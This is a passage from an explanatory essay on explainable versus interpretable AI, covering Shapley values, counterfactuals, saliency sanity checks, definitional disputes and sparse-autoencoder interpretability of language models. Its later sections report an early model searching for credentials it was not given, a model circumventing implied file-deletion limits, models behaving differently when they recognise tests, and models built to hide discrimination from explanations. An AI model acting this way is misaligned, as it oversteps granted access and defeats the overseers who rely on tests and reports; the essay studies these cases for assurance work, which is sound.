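| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
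| B, then A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The two models get identical attributions. If the applicant loses the stable income, someone who has read the explanation might subtract 0.35 from 0.90 and expect a score of 0.55, which is enough for approval. This is right for g, but f gives 0.40, which is too low. The attributions are calculated correctly, but Shapley values divide a difference fairly between the inputs and don't predict what happens when one input changes.

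Another baseline can reveal the difference between the models. If the baseline is an applicant with no recent default and no stable income, A gets 0.50 under f and 0.35 under g. But an assurer who didn't already know about the interaction would have no particular reason to choose this baseline. SHAP usually takes its baseline from the training data. With many inputs, it also has to estimate the values from a sample of the possible combinations.

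A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. A simple way to find one is to list possible changes, run the model with each, and report the smallest that reverses the decision. If an applicant had neither fact, g would approve them once they had no recent default, while f would also require a stable income. For the applicant with both facts, losing either one would reverse f's decision, but only a recent default would reverse g's. Counterfactuals therefore distinguish the two models for this applicant, even though the applicant's Shapley values are the same under both.

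Counterfactual explanations also have gaps. As Phillips and colleagues point out, several very different changes may reverse the same decision, and the explanation often mentions just one. The smallest change may also be one the applicant cannot make, such as undoing a recent default. And a counterfactual does not show how close the original score was to the threshold unless the lender adds that information.

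### Testing explanations against the model

Researchers often test an attribution by removing the inputs it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. In the lending example, removing the stable income lowers g's score by 0.35, which matches its Shapley value, but lowers f's score by 0.50. Removing the clean default record lowers g's score by 0.45 and f's by 0.60. The test therefore reveals the difference between the models. The test is harder to interpret with images, because removing pixels may change the output simply by making the picture unlike those the model was trained on. Hooker and colleagues addressed this by retraining the model without the pixels. But the test then measures a new model, and an outside assurer often cannot retrain the original.

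Saliency maps are attributions for images that colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. Even a convincing map, such as one that outlines a bird, might reflect only the picture and not what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change a great deal when the weights are replaced.

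Two methods passed, the plain gradient and GradCAM. The plain gradient measures how quickly the output responds to a small change in each pixel, and GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer to find important regions. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating the gradient, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

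Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, and would also give 0.35 and 0.45 for the applicant with both facts under f. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several rounds of randomisation, but the sets of pixels that counted for and against the classification changed almost immediately. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed this change.

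In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with more than 95% accuracy. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the output, although the labels were now unrelated to the digits. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures similar to some of the saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the weight test depend on the images and the task. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. This is a reasonable objection to rejecting a method because of one test, since a picture of a single bird contains little else for a map to highlight. It does not refute the original finding that some maps stayed the same after the network had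 lost everything it learned.

Newer methods have passed the weight test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that maps from its method, WAM, became much less similar to the originals as more layers were randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also found low similarity for HiT, an image classifier designed to show which patches of a picture it uses. It concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test cannot establish this. Passing rules out one serious fault without showing that a map is faithful, since a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would also pass.

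Developers can also deliberately build models that produce misleading explanations. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate by race or gender while its LIME and SHAP explanations give no sign of it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. It is safer for an assurer to compare the model's decisions for different groups of real applicants than to rely on the supplier's explanations as evidence that the model treats them equally.

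### When methods disagree

Explanation methods often give different explanations of the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

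The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five inputs with three in common score 0.6. They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed across types of model and data. In a further survey of 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

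LIME and SHAP can be expected to disagree somewhat because they measure different things. LIME describes how the model behaves near a case, while SHAP divides the prediction's distance from a baseline among the features. Agreement between them does not prove that they are accurate. In the lending example, both methods rank the default record above income and give both features a positive sign, but this ranking is the same for f and g, so it cannot be used to tell which model the lender is using.

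### What attributions cannot establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem in the lending example is general. Its theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

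A complete attribution may not show how changing an input would change the score, even when the model has only one input. Suppose a score depends only on income, and the baseline is an income of zero, which scores 0.20. In one model, each extra £1,000 adds 0.01. In another, each extra £1,000 adds 0.02 up to £30,000 and subtracts 0.02 after that. Both models give 0.60 to an applicant who earns £40,000, so a complete method must attribute the 0.40 difference from the baseline to income in both cases. But a pay rise would help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second. An applicant who earns £60,000 scores 0.20 under the second model, so income gets an attribution of zero even though a small change in income would change the score.

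The main theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose an assurer uses an attribution to decide whether a higher income raises or lowers the score near a particular applicant. The assurer has one worst-case probability of answering correctly when a higher income raises the score, and another when it lowers the score. By the theorem, these add up to at most 1, which the assurer could also achieve by tossing a coin.

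The result assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case, that the baseline includes values further away, and that the possible models include piecewise linear ones, such as some neural networks. It does not apply to linear models like g, whose attributions predict the effect of a change. It also covers only the worst case, so attributions might still work well on the networks people actually train.

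Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, took 20 test cases, and varied individual inputs by up to 10% of their range to see how the models responded. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at identifying both which direction of change would raise the output and which inputs the model was sensitive to. Simpler methods, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

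These findings matter because people already use attributions in this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival results. The values alone could not establish this, though it may well be true.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a bleaker conclusion about ordinary attributions, proving that they fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes giving credit to groups of inputs as well as to single ones. For f, this could mean giving 0.20 to A, 0.30 to B and 0.30 to the combination. That would distinguish f from g, where the combination gets no credit. But a model with many inputs has a huge number of possible groups, so someone has to choose which ones to report.

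### Judging an explanation by its task

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept all of these results and reply that an explanation is only good or bad for a particular purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend defining the task first. Adebayo and colleagues' advice to reject a method when it ignores something the task depends on also fits this view. For example, a map that ignores the network's weights is useless for finding faults in the network.

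The defenders' strongest case is debugging, where an explanation only has to suggest where to look. Turek describes a tool for finding "poisoned" image classifiers, which have been tampered with so that a hidden trigger causes a wrong output. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems alone. Another technique, guided zoom, checks whether a classifier's evidence for an output resembles the evidence it relied on in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird pictures, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Developers can measure such gains without proving that the explanations are faithful. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want the field to stop basing users' trust on post-hoc explanations, accept that the tools are useful for debugging.

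Another common task is recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. Querying the model directly is often best for this. An assurer can enter the changed application into f and see whether it is approved, without using an attribution. Checking whether a model is sensitive to an input at all takes more work. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models whose output never changes faster than their input, and ask whether a 5% change in the input can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random queries would detect such sensitivity to one input about 92% of the time. For ten inputs together, they estimate that detecting it more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach suits specific questions better than a general search.

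The defenders' reply is convincing, but it narrows what a supplier can claim from "this system is explainable" to something like "every declined applicant is told of a change that would have led to approval". An assurer can test this claim on a sample of letters to declined applicants. The test would not show whether applicants understand the letters, or whether the lender will still be using the same model by the time they have made the change.

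An explanation that justifies a decision to the person it affects is harder to check than one that helps a developer repair a system. A developer who is misled will probably find out when the repair fails, but an applicant who receives a plausible but false reason for a refusal may never discover the mistake.

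## Five ways of separating explainable from interpretable

People use "interpretable" and "explainable" AI in at least five ways, which lead to different verdicts on the same system. Some authors treat the two words as synonyms, while the national measurement institutes of the US and the UK use them in opposite ways. A supplier who promises "an interpretable system" could therefore be promising several different things.

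### What each usage means

The simplest usage makes no distinction between the two terms. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of what social scientists know about explanation, uses both for how well an observer can understand the cause of a decision. An observer can reach that understanding through an explanation or through a model that is easy to follow. A lender who adopts this usage only has to ask whether the applicant understands why the application failed, regardless of whether the applicant read the formula for g or a letter about f.

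Rudin's case against explaining opaque models depends on a sharper contrast between interpretable models, which people understand directly, and explainable AI, which adds a second account to a model they cannot follow. Afroogh and colleagues define an interpretable model as a "glass box" that AI developers and subject experts can understand directly, with variables and mechanisms that fit scientific knowledge of the subject. Their explainable AI uses a second, approximate model, or a measure of each variable's importance, to account for an opaque model. Explanation is meant to help end-users understand the model's decisions and trust it, while interpretation is meant to find out how the model really works. The two labels are mutually exclusive in this usage because an interpretable model does not need explainable AI.

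NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output given its purpose. Explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why", including what the decision means to the user. For an applicant who scored 0.45 under g, the "how" is the sum 0.10 + 0.35. The "why" might be that a recent default makes the loan riskier than the lender accepts.

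The chapter refers readers to David Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). For Broniatowski, explaining an output means accurately describing the mechanism that produced it, often so that someone can improve the algorithm. Interpreting the output means relating it to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. A developer will usually want an explanation, while a loan applicant will usually want an interpretation.

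NIST has changed its wording. In a draft taxonomy of AI risk, NIST (2021) tied explainability to whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability to whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. In the draft, both depended on how people perceive a system. By 2023, NIST defined explainability as a representation, which can exist even if nobody understands it. A further revision of the framework is in progress.

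Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treat interpretability as a passive property of a model and explainability as an active one. A model is interpretable to the extent that it makes sense to a human observer as it stands. It is explainable if it does something to clarify its internal functions. A model can be both. Anyone can follow g as it stands, so it is interpretable, and it would also be explainable if the lender's software printed the calculation for each applicant. Zhong nevertheless lists this survey among the works that use the two words interchangeably.

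Hogenhout (2021), in *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations*, places explainability and interpretability on one spectrum. An AI system is explainable if someone can explain its functioning to stakeholders in non-technical terms. It is interpretable if stakeholders can also study how it makes decisions. The distinction is loose, because the same glossary also calls "interpretable" a synonym of "explainable" or a closely related term. Hogenhout, whose paper does not necessarily represent the UN's official views, thinks the names of ethical frameworks matter much less than the principles in them. That is reasonable for someone drafting principles, but an auditor has to decide whether a particular system complies with them.

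Some definitions mix these usages. Levene and colleagues assign "how" to interpretability and "why" to explainability, the reverse of NIST. If a neural network predicts the temperature, interpretability concerns how it arrives at the number and explainability concerns why. They see interpretability as mainly for developers and explainability as mainly for end-users. Their usage is closest to Rudin's, since "interpretable" refers to the inner workings of the model, but they also call interpretability the more comprehensive of the two, which is closer to Hogenhout's usage. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) assign "how" and "why" the same way in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*.

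"How" and "why" are poor guides to the distinction. An analyst asked how g came to decline an applicant with only a stable income will answer that 0.45 is less than 0.50. The analyst will probably give the same answer if asked why, perhaps noting that a clean record would have added another 0.45. With a model this simple, one calculation answers both questions. The answers differ when the model is opaque, or when "why" is a question about the lender's reasons for caring about defaults, which are not in the model.

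### The usages applied to four cases

Two of the test cases are familiar. One is model g, and another is model f with its Shapley values for an applicant who has both facts in their favour. The other two are new:

- The lender publishes a complete formula full of logarithms. Its analysts can follow the formula, but an applicant who wants to use it cannot.
- A sealed system that nobody can inspect tells an applicant: "We declined you because of your default in March. Without it, we would have approved you." This is true.

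| Usage | Model g | Model f with attributions | Published formula | Sealed system with a true reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Both | Both, but only in part | Neither | Both |
| Direct understanding or a second account | Interpretable only | Explainable only | Interpretable only | Explainable only |
| Meaning or mechanism | Explainable, and interpretable once the applicant knows what the score means | Interpretable at most | Explainable only | Interpretable only |
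| Passive or active | Interpretable only | Explainable only | Neither | Explainable only |
| One spectrum | Both | Explainable only | No clear answer | Explainable only |

Everyone would agree that g is easy to understand, but the labels for it still vary. For Rudin, it needs no explanation. For NIST, the formula perfectly represents the mechanism, but a score of 0.45 means little to an applicant who does not know about the threshold.

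The attributions for f are an awkward case for NIST's usage. They cannot be a good representation of the mechanism, because g has the same attributions but works differently. They might still help with interpretability. NIST suggests that organisations can often address risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction, and an attribution put into words might serve as such a description. Under Rudin's usage, f with attributions is a standard example of explainable AI and could never be interpretable.

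Whether the published formula is interpretable depends on whose understanding counts. Afroogh and colleagues require only that developers and experts in the subject understand an interpretable model, so the applicant's difficulty is irrelevant. Miller and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues refer to an observer, and if the observer is the applicant, the formula is not interpretable. Levene and colleagues give a medical example, in which a clinician who knows some statistics may understand an explanation of a diagnosis that means nothing to the patient. They conclude that the quality of an explanation depends partly on how much of it the recipient understands.

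NIST also advises organisations to fit their descriptions of how a system works to the user's role, knowledge and skill. Publishing the formula is not enough to follow that advice, but the formula does fit the definition of explainability, which mentions only a representation of the mechanisms.

Hogenhout's spectrum has no obvious place for the formula. Interpretability is supposed to add to explainability the chance to study how the system decides. Anyone with enough mathematics can study how the formula decides, but it comes without the plain account that is supposed to be the starting point. The sealed system comes with a plain account, but nobody can study how it decides. Because a system can have either quality without the other, a single scale cannot represent both.

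### Contracts and audits that leave the definition open

Rudin's usage and NIST's give opposite verdicts on both labels for the published formula and the sealed system, which could easily cause a dispute. Suppose a bank orders a credit model under a contract that requires it to be "interpretable", and the supplier delivers the sealed system. The supplier points out that every applicant receives a true and meaningful reason, which is how NIST suggests dealing with risks to interpretability. The bank wanted a model like g and replies, citing Rudin, that no letter can make an opaque model interpretable. Each side is relying on a published definition. The bank may not notice the problem until a regulator asks how the model treats people who have recently moved house, and nobody can look inside to find out.

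Requiring a system to be "explainable and interpretable" does not solve the problem if the supplier can choose a definition for each word. The sealed system passes as explainable in Rudin's sense and interpretable in NIST's, although nobody can inspect it. The published formula passes with the two definitions swapped, although the applicant cannot read it.

European and U.S. experts wrote the first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* partly to improve legal certainty and reduce the cost of compliance. The document identifies 65 terms and lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, but it defines neither word. Its annex of terms whose definitions are delayed by legislation or other official processes does not include them either. A contract that relied on this document for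 its definitions would therefore leave the meaning of both words open.

The list does define opacity, as a state in which a system's processes, functions, output or behaviour are unavailable or incomprehensible to *all* stakeholders. The published formula is not opaque by this definition, because the lender's analysts understand it. Afroogh and colleagues think opacity depends on the person, so for them the same formula can be opaque to the applicant.

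Auditors have a similar problem when they compare systems. If two suppliers reported on "interpretability", one following NIST and the other Levene and colleagues, the first would discuss what the outputs mean to users and the second the inner workings of the model. If an auditor gave each supplier a mark out of five for interpretability, the marks would measure different things. The date of the definition also matters, since a system with a published but unreadable formula could fail the explainability test in the 2021 draft and pass the one in the 2023 framework.

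The parties can avoid most of this by naming the document and edition they mean. Better still, they can replace the label with a statement of what a particular person must be able to do. A bank's contract could require that an analyst can calculate any applicant's score by hand, which rules out the sealed system. It could also require that every declined applicant receives a true reason that they understand, which rules out the published formula on its own.

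### Can a second model be completely faithful?

Rudin's usage treats a second account as inferior to direct understanding, and Afroogh and colleagues try to show that this must be so. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a second model explains an opaque one.
2. If the second model clearly has the same mechanisms, values and variables as the original, or scientifically relevant ones, so that it is completely faithful, then the original is no longer opaque.
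3. But the original is opaque.
4. Therefore, the second model is unfaithful, or nobody knows whether it is faithful.

The last few words add to Rudin's point that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original. A simple surrogate might happen to match f perfectly, but unless someone can establish that it does, people who read the surrogate don't know how f works.

The second step needs the extra premise that people can follow the second model. If the lender copies f's neural network onto another computer, the copy is completely faithful, but f remains as opaque as before. The premise is easy to add, since nobody would offer such a copy as an explanation.

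Afroogh and colleagues' standard of faithfulness is also very strict, because it requires the internal processes of the two models to be approximately the same. The four-term formula for f gives the right score for all four kinds of applicant, but it would be unfaithful in their sense if f's network reached those scores by a completely different route. An assurer who wants to know whom f approves could still confirm the match with four queries and then rely on the formula.

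Partial explanations are a more serious difficulty. In the formal version of the argument, Afroogh and colleagues define a set P of second models that do not "completely and faithfully" match the original, where completeness means sufficient detail about how the original works. A model that lacks either quality belongs to P, so the set includes both invented stories and true but incomplete statements. The argument treats them all alike, assuming that the relation between any member of P and the original remains opaque and that explaining it requires a third model. If the third model is complete and faithful, all the models are interpretable and explainable AI is unnecessary. If it is not, a fourth model is required, and so on without end.

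A partial explanation that is true need not start this regress. For example, suppose an applicant has neither fact in their favour, and the explanation states that f would still decline them if they found a stable job. This statement leaves out most of what f does, so it would belong to P. But an assurer can enter the changed application into f and see that the score is 0.30, so nobody needs a third model to explain how the statement relates to f.

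Broader statements are harder to check. With thirty yes-or-no facts, an assurer could not realistically try every combination, so checking a claim about all applicants would take a sample or a proof. Levene and colleagues mention that formal verification, which aims to prove mathematically that a system has a property, can also produce comprehensible explanations. Where such a proof is feasible, it might show that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. People would then know something important about the network, even though they still could not follow how it works.

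Elsewhere in their paper, Afroogh and colleagues accept that an explanation can be faithful but incomplete. They describe Rudin's example of a method that gave almost identical explanations for why a picture of a dog might be labelled "husky" and why it might be labelled "flute". They comment that these explanations were incomplete even if they were faithful. Their general conclusion excludes this possibility, at least when an assurer has confirmed that the partial explanation is true.

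The husky example also shows that a true explanation can be useless. A map may correctly mark the part of the picture that the network used, yet not help anyone understand why the network answered "husky" and not "flute". Defenders of partial explanations therefore have to show that these contain enough to answer the question someone is asking.

The worry that we don't know whether an explanation is faithful is more convincing when the explanation contains no specific claim that people can check. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which a language model assigned protocols for neuroradiology scans, and an attribution method highlighted the words that most influenced it. Removing those words made the model perform much worse, which suggests that they did influence it. But experts found that the method often missed the clinically decisive words and highlighted generic ones. The model may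 have relied on the wrong words, or the attribution method may have misrepresented it. The removal test may also have identified only some of the words behind the predictions. This makes it hard to know which component to repair, and a doctor who sees the highlighted words has no good way to tell whether they are faithful.

The argument does establish that no second model can be complete, readable and known to be faithful while the original remains opaque. This is a strong objection to suppliers who present a surrogate as a description of the whole model. It has little force against a single checkable statement, which Afroogh and colleagues might not count as a second model. However, a supplier could misuse true but partial statements to win end-users' trust.

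### Attempts to unify the definitions

Zhong found three views in the literature on how the two properties relate. Some authors think that interpretable models can explain their outputs by default. Others think that explainable models are interpretable by default, but that some interpretable models do not give valid explanations. A third group makes no distinction. Zhong proposes using the words to describe what people do, rather than as rival labels for whole systems. People interpret information when they make sense of it, and explain it when they convey it to someone else. An assurer can then ask separately whether people can interpret the data, the model and the explanation, and whether anyone can explain a given result.

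Zhong's definitions work well on the difficult cases. The sealed system gives an explanation that the applicant can interpret, but nobody can interpret its model. An analyst can interpret the published formula but the applicant cannot, and nobody has yet explained the applicant's result. Rudin and NIST could both agree with these descriptions. They disagree mainly about whether "interpretable" should describe the model or its output, and Zhong's definitions make it unnecessary to choose.

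Zhong's framework also preserves Rudin's concern with where an explanation comes from. It keeps a record for each claim in an explanation, including its source, the operation that produced it, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations. For example, the rule "approve applicants who have both facts in their favour" reads the same whether an analyst copied it from a rule list that makes the decisions or fitted it to f's answers, but the record would show which the analyst did. If a claim has no traceable source, the framework marks it as unresolved. The sealed system's reason would probably get this mark, even though it is true.

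The framework does not determine whether an explanation is true or whether anyone understands it. The sealed system could give a false reason and still count as explainable, because Zhong's definition only requires an account that is *intended* to make something understandable. Zhong accepts this and leaves both questions to separate tests. The framework has also had little testing. Zhong applied it to three outside methods, chosen for their variety, but no second person repeated the exercise and there was no user study. Two auditors might therefore fill in the record differently for the same system.

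Paterakis and colleagues define explainability as the process of providing an explanation that is both accurate and easy to understand, so a false explanation would not qualify. Their definitions are circular, because they define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model's behaviour in understandable terms, then require explanations to be interpretable. This requirement makes interpretability a part of explainability, the reverse of Hogenhout's definition. They also use "complete" to mean accurate, while Afroogh and colleagues use it to mean sufficiently detailed. A contract that demands "complete explanations" could therefore lead to the same kind of dispute as one that demands an interpretable model.

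Their main proposal, "holistic" explainable AI, covers much more than individual decisions. It has six components: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, the model's quality and the channel used to deliver explanations. It comes with a bank of 112 questions that different users might ask. Under this proposal, the lender might have to explain how it filled in missing incomes and how accurate f is for self-employed applicants. Assurers could use the questions as a checklist, since most explanation methods deal only with a model's output. But the proposal defines "explainable" more broadly than any of the five usages, so a supplier who gave a true and readable reason for every decision would still not meet it.

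## Interpretability and explanation in large language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. People cannot follow how such a network computes its output, so by Rudin's standard it is opaque and any explanation of it is post hoc. But researchers can study the trained network's actual computation, whereas a surrogate model only imitates its outputs. The model can also generate text about its own answers, and when this text comes before the answer, as it sometimes does, it may help produce the answer.

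Suppose the lender now uses a language model that reads an applicant's letter and bank statements, makes a decision and writes down reasons. To check whether these are the real reasons, an assurer can look inside the model or examine what it writes.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations by finding out how neurons, layers and other components together implement algorithms. Afroogh and colleagues classify it as an "explanation attempt", which is understandable because the work starts after training, as LIME does. But it fits what they call interpretation much better, because it studies the model's own mechanism. Their definition of interpretable AI also allows a model's transparency to be "immediate or achieved", so research could make an opaque network interpretable, although nobody has come close to this for a whole large language model.

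### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

When a network processes text, its units produce numbers called activations. These change with every input, while the network's parameters stay fixed after training. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many units. They call such a pattern a feature if it seems to correspond to something specific, such as a question mark or a risky piece of code.

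The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, it looks for sparse, linear reconstructions of the activations. In outline, researchers do the following:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. Each record is a list of numbers, x.
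2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each x as a sum a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ. Each d is a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as x, and each a is the strength of one feature in this text.
3. They penalise the use of many features at once. If x′ is the rebuilt list, a common version minimises |x − x′|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ), where no a is negative and λ sets the size of the penalty.
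4. They read the texts in which a feature is strongest and give it a label.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, at a penalty of 7λ, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone, at a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower. This makes the result easier to read, but the researchers chose the penalty, and the language model may not use that direction for anything.

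Dictionaries of features for real language models can be very large. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features for a single layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), also at Google DeepMind, released autoencoders for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, partly because the cost of training a full set had limited research outside industry.

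There are too many features to label by hand, so a language model often labels them. Smith and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the labelling model receives examples of text where the feature is active and where it is not, and describes what activates it. The model then uses this description to estimate how active the feature will be in new texts. The label's score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the feature's actual activity. A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but it does not show how the feature affects the output.

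Researchers can test how a feature affects a model's output by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model is running, or subtracting it. Steering can also help them find circuits, which are chains of features in which some activate or suppress others and so affect the output. Model f, for example, might contain a circuit with one feature for a stable income, another for a clean default record, and a third that is active only when the first two are. If the third feature produces the extra 0.30 for the combination, suppressing it should reduce the score of an applicant with a stable income and a clean record from 0.90 to 0.60. If the score stays at 0.90, the network must combine the two facts somewhere else.

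Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos Preview reports a case in which a user asked an early version to fix a bug and submit the result with a signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign, so it searched for credentials that nobody had given it. During the search, a feature that the researchers had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active.

When the researchers steered against this feature, the model stopped searching and carried on with the task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards the feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. This suggests that the feature did not simply drive the bad behaviour. In some other settings, slight steering towards such a feature made misbehaviour more frequent, and refusals took over only at higher strengths.

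Anthropic's explanation is that the feature makes the forbidden action more salient and, when strong enough, also engages a "guilt/refusal circuit" that overrides the action. Anthropic infers this partly from the pattern of behaviour. It also compared the feature with directions that represent emotions, and the ten most similar were all negative and agitated, such as "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarity was only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The steering results are stronger, and they show that an assurer can't infer a feature's effect from its label. Suppressing every feature with an alarming name might remove some that help make the model refuse.

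### Internal analysis as assurance evidence

Developers now use interpretability methods in their safety reports. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic first identified features for a list of worrying concepts, including deception and unsafe behaviour. It then regularly took transcripts from the later stages of training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers discarded groups with an innocent explanation, such as a story in which a character deceives someone, and read the most worrying ones themselves.

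In one transcript, the task involved deleting files, but a bug in the exercise left the model without a tool for this, so it emptied them instead. This solution was valid and would have passed a test of the output. The pipeline flagged it because a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active during the model's reasoning about this workaround. It is unclear what that label means for a neural network, but it led the researchers to a real concern that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions.

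The pipeline finds transcripts worth reading, but an assurer cannot use it to estimate how common misbehaviour is. If the transcripts resemble the comparison set, the threshold flags roughly the top 1% for each feature, however often the model misbehaves. The pipeline also misses misbehaviour that activates none of the chosen features. Anthropic warns that it ran these analyses on various early versions of the model, which may not behave like the final one.

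Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders do anything useful that simpler methods cannot, using the task of detecting harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They used 4,046 requests for training, 1,014 for validation and another 3,850 that differed from the training data. The last set included disguised harmful requests and innocent ones that looked harmful, such as a request to capitalize a harmful-sounding text.

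The simpler method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. The researchers measured performance as the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The probe achieved 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A detector based on the best single feature could not fit the training data. A detector that combined about twenty features could, but it did worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, where the researchers had expected features to have the advantage.

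The autoencoder also lost information. A linear probe fitted to the rebuilt activations instead of the originals performed worse, by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar requests. Further training on conversations reduced the second drop to 0.039. Smith and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have learned the model's concepts badly, or that "harmful intent" may not be a single concept in the model. Either way, they gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

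The linear probe did best in this comparison, but it is awkward for an assurer. It applies thousands of weights to numbers that mean nothing to people, so it is not decomposable in Lipton's sense. It can be excellent at flagging problems, but it explains very little about why it flagged them.

Features did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. A feature for question marks was good at detecting harmless requests because only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by learning punctuation. The researchers corrected the data before running the comparison, which probably made the probe look better. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws about as well with simple methods. Smith and colleagues still think features are most promising for investigating unexplained behaviour, and cite Marks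 and colleagues, who audited a model with a hidden objective.

A more basic doubt is whether the features are real. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs it tested recovered only 7–9% of these features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, just as identical Shapley values could not show that f and g worked in the same way. Artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter, so the result does not prove that autoencoders do equally badly on language models.

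Developers continue to use internal analysis, including to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This matters to assurers because tests are misleading if a model behaves better in them than in use. As cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural tests, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

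cheema's post fairly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. If awareness made the model more cautious in the 43% of transcripts where it appeared, the model would behave worse in real use than the tests suggest. If it only made the model remark that the scenario looked artificial, the tests might be sound. An assurer could use the 43% figure as a reason to run more realistic tests, but not to correct the existing results.

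### Translating activations into words

Some tools describe activations in ordinary language, so they mix internal analysis with self-explanation. For the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic trained an earlier version of the model to take activations as input and summarise their content in words. Anthropic warns that these summaries "may confabulate" details. The researchers treat repeated mentions of a concept, especially at several points in a text, as solid evidence that the activations represent it.

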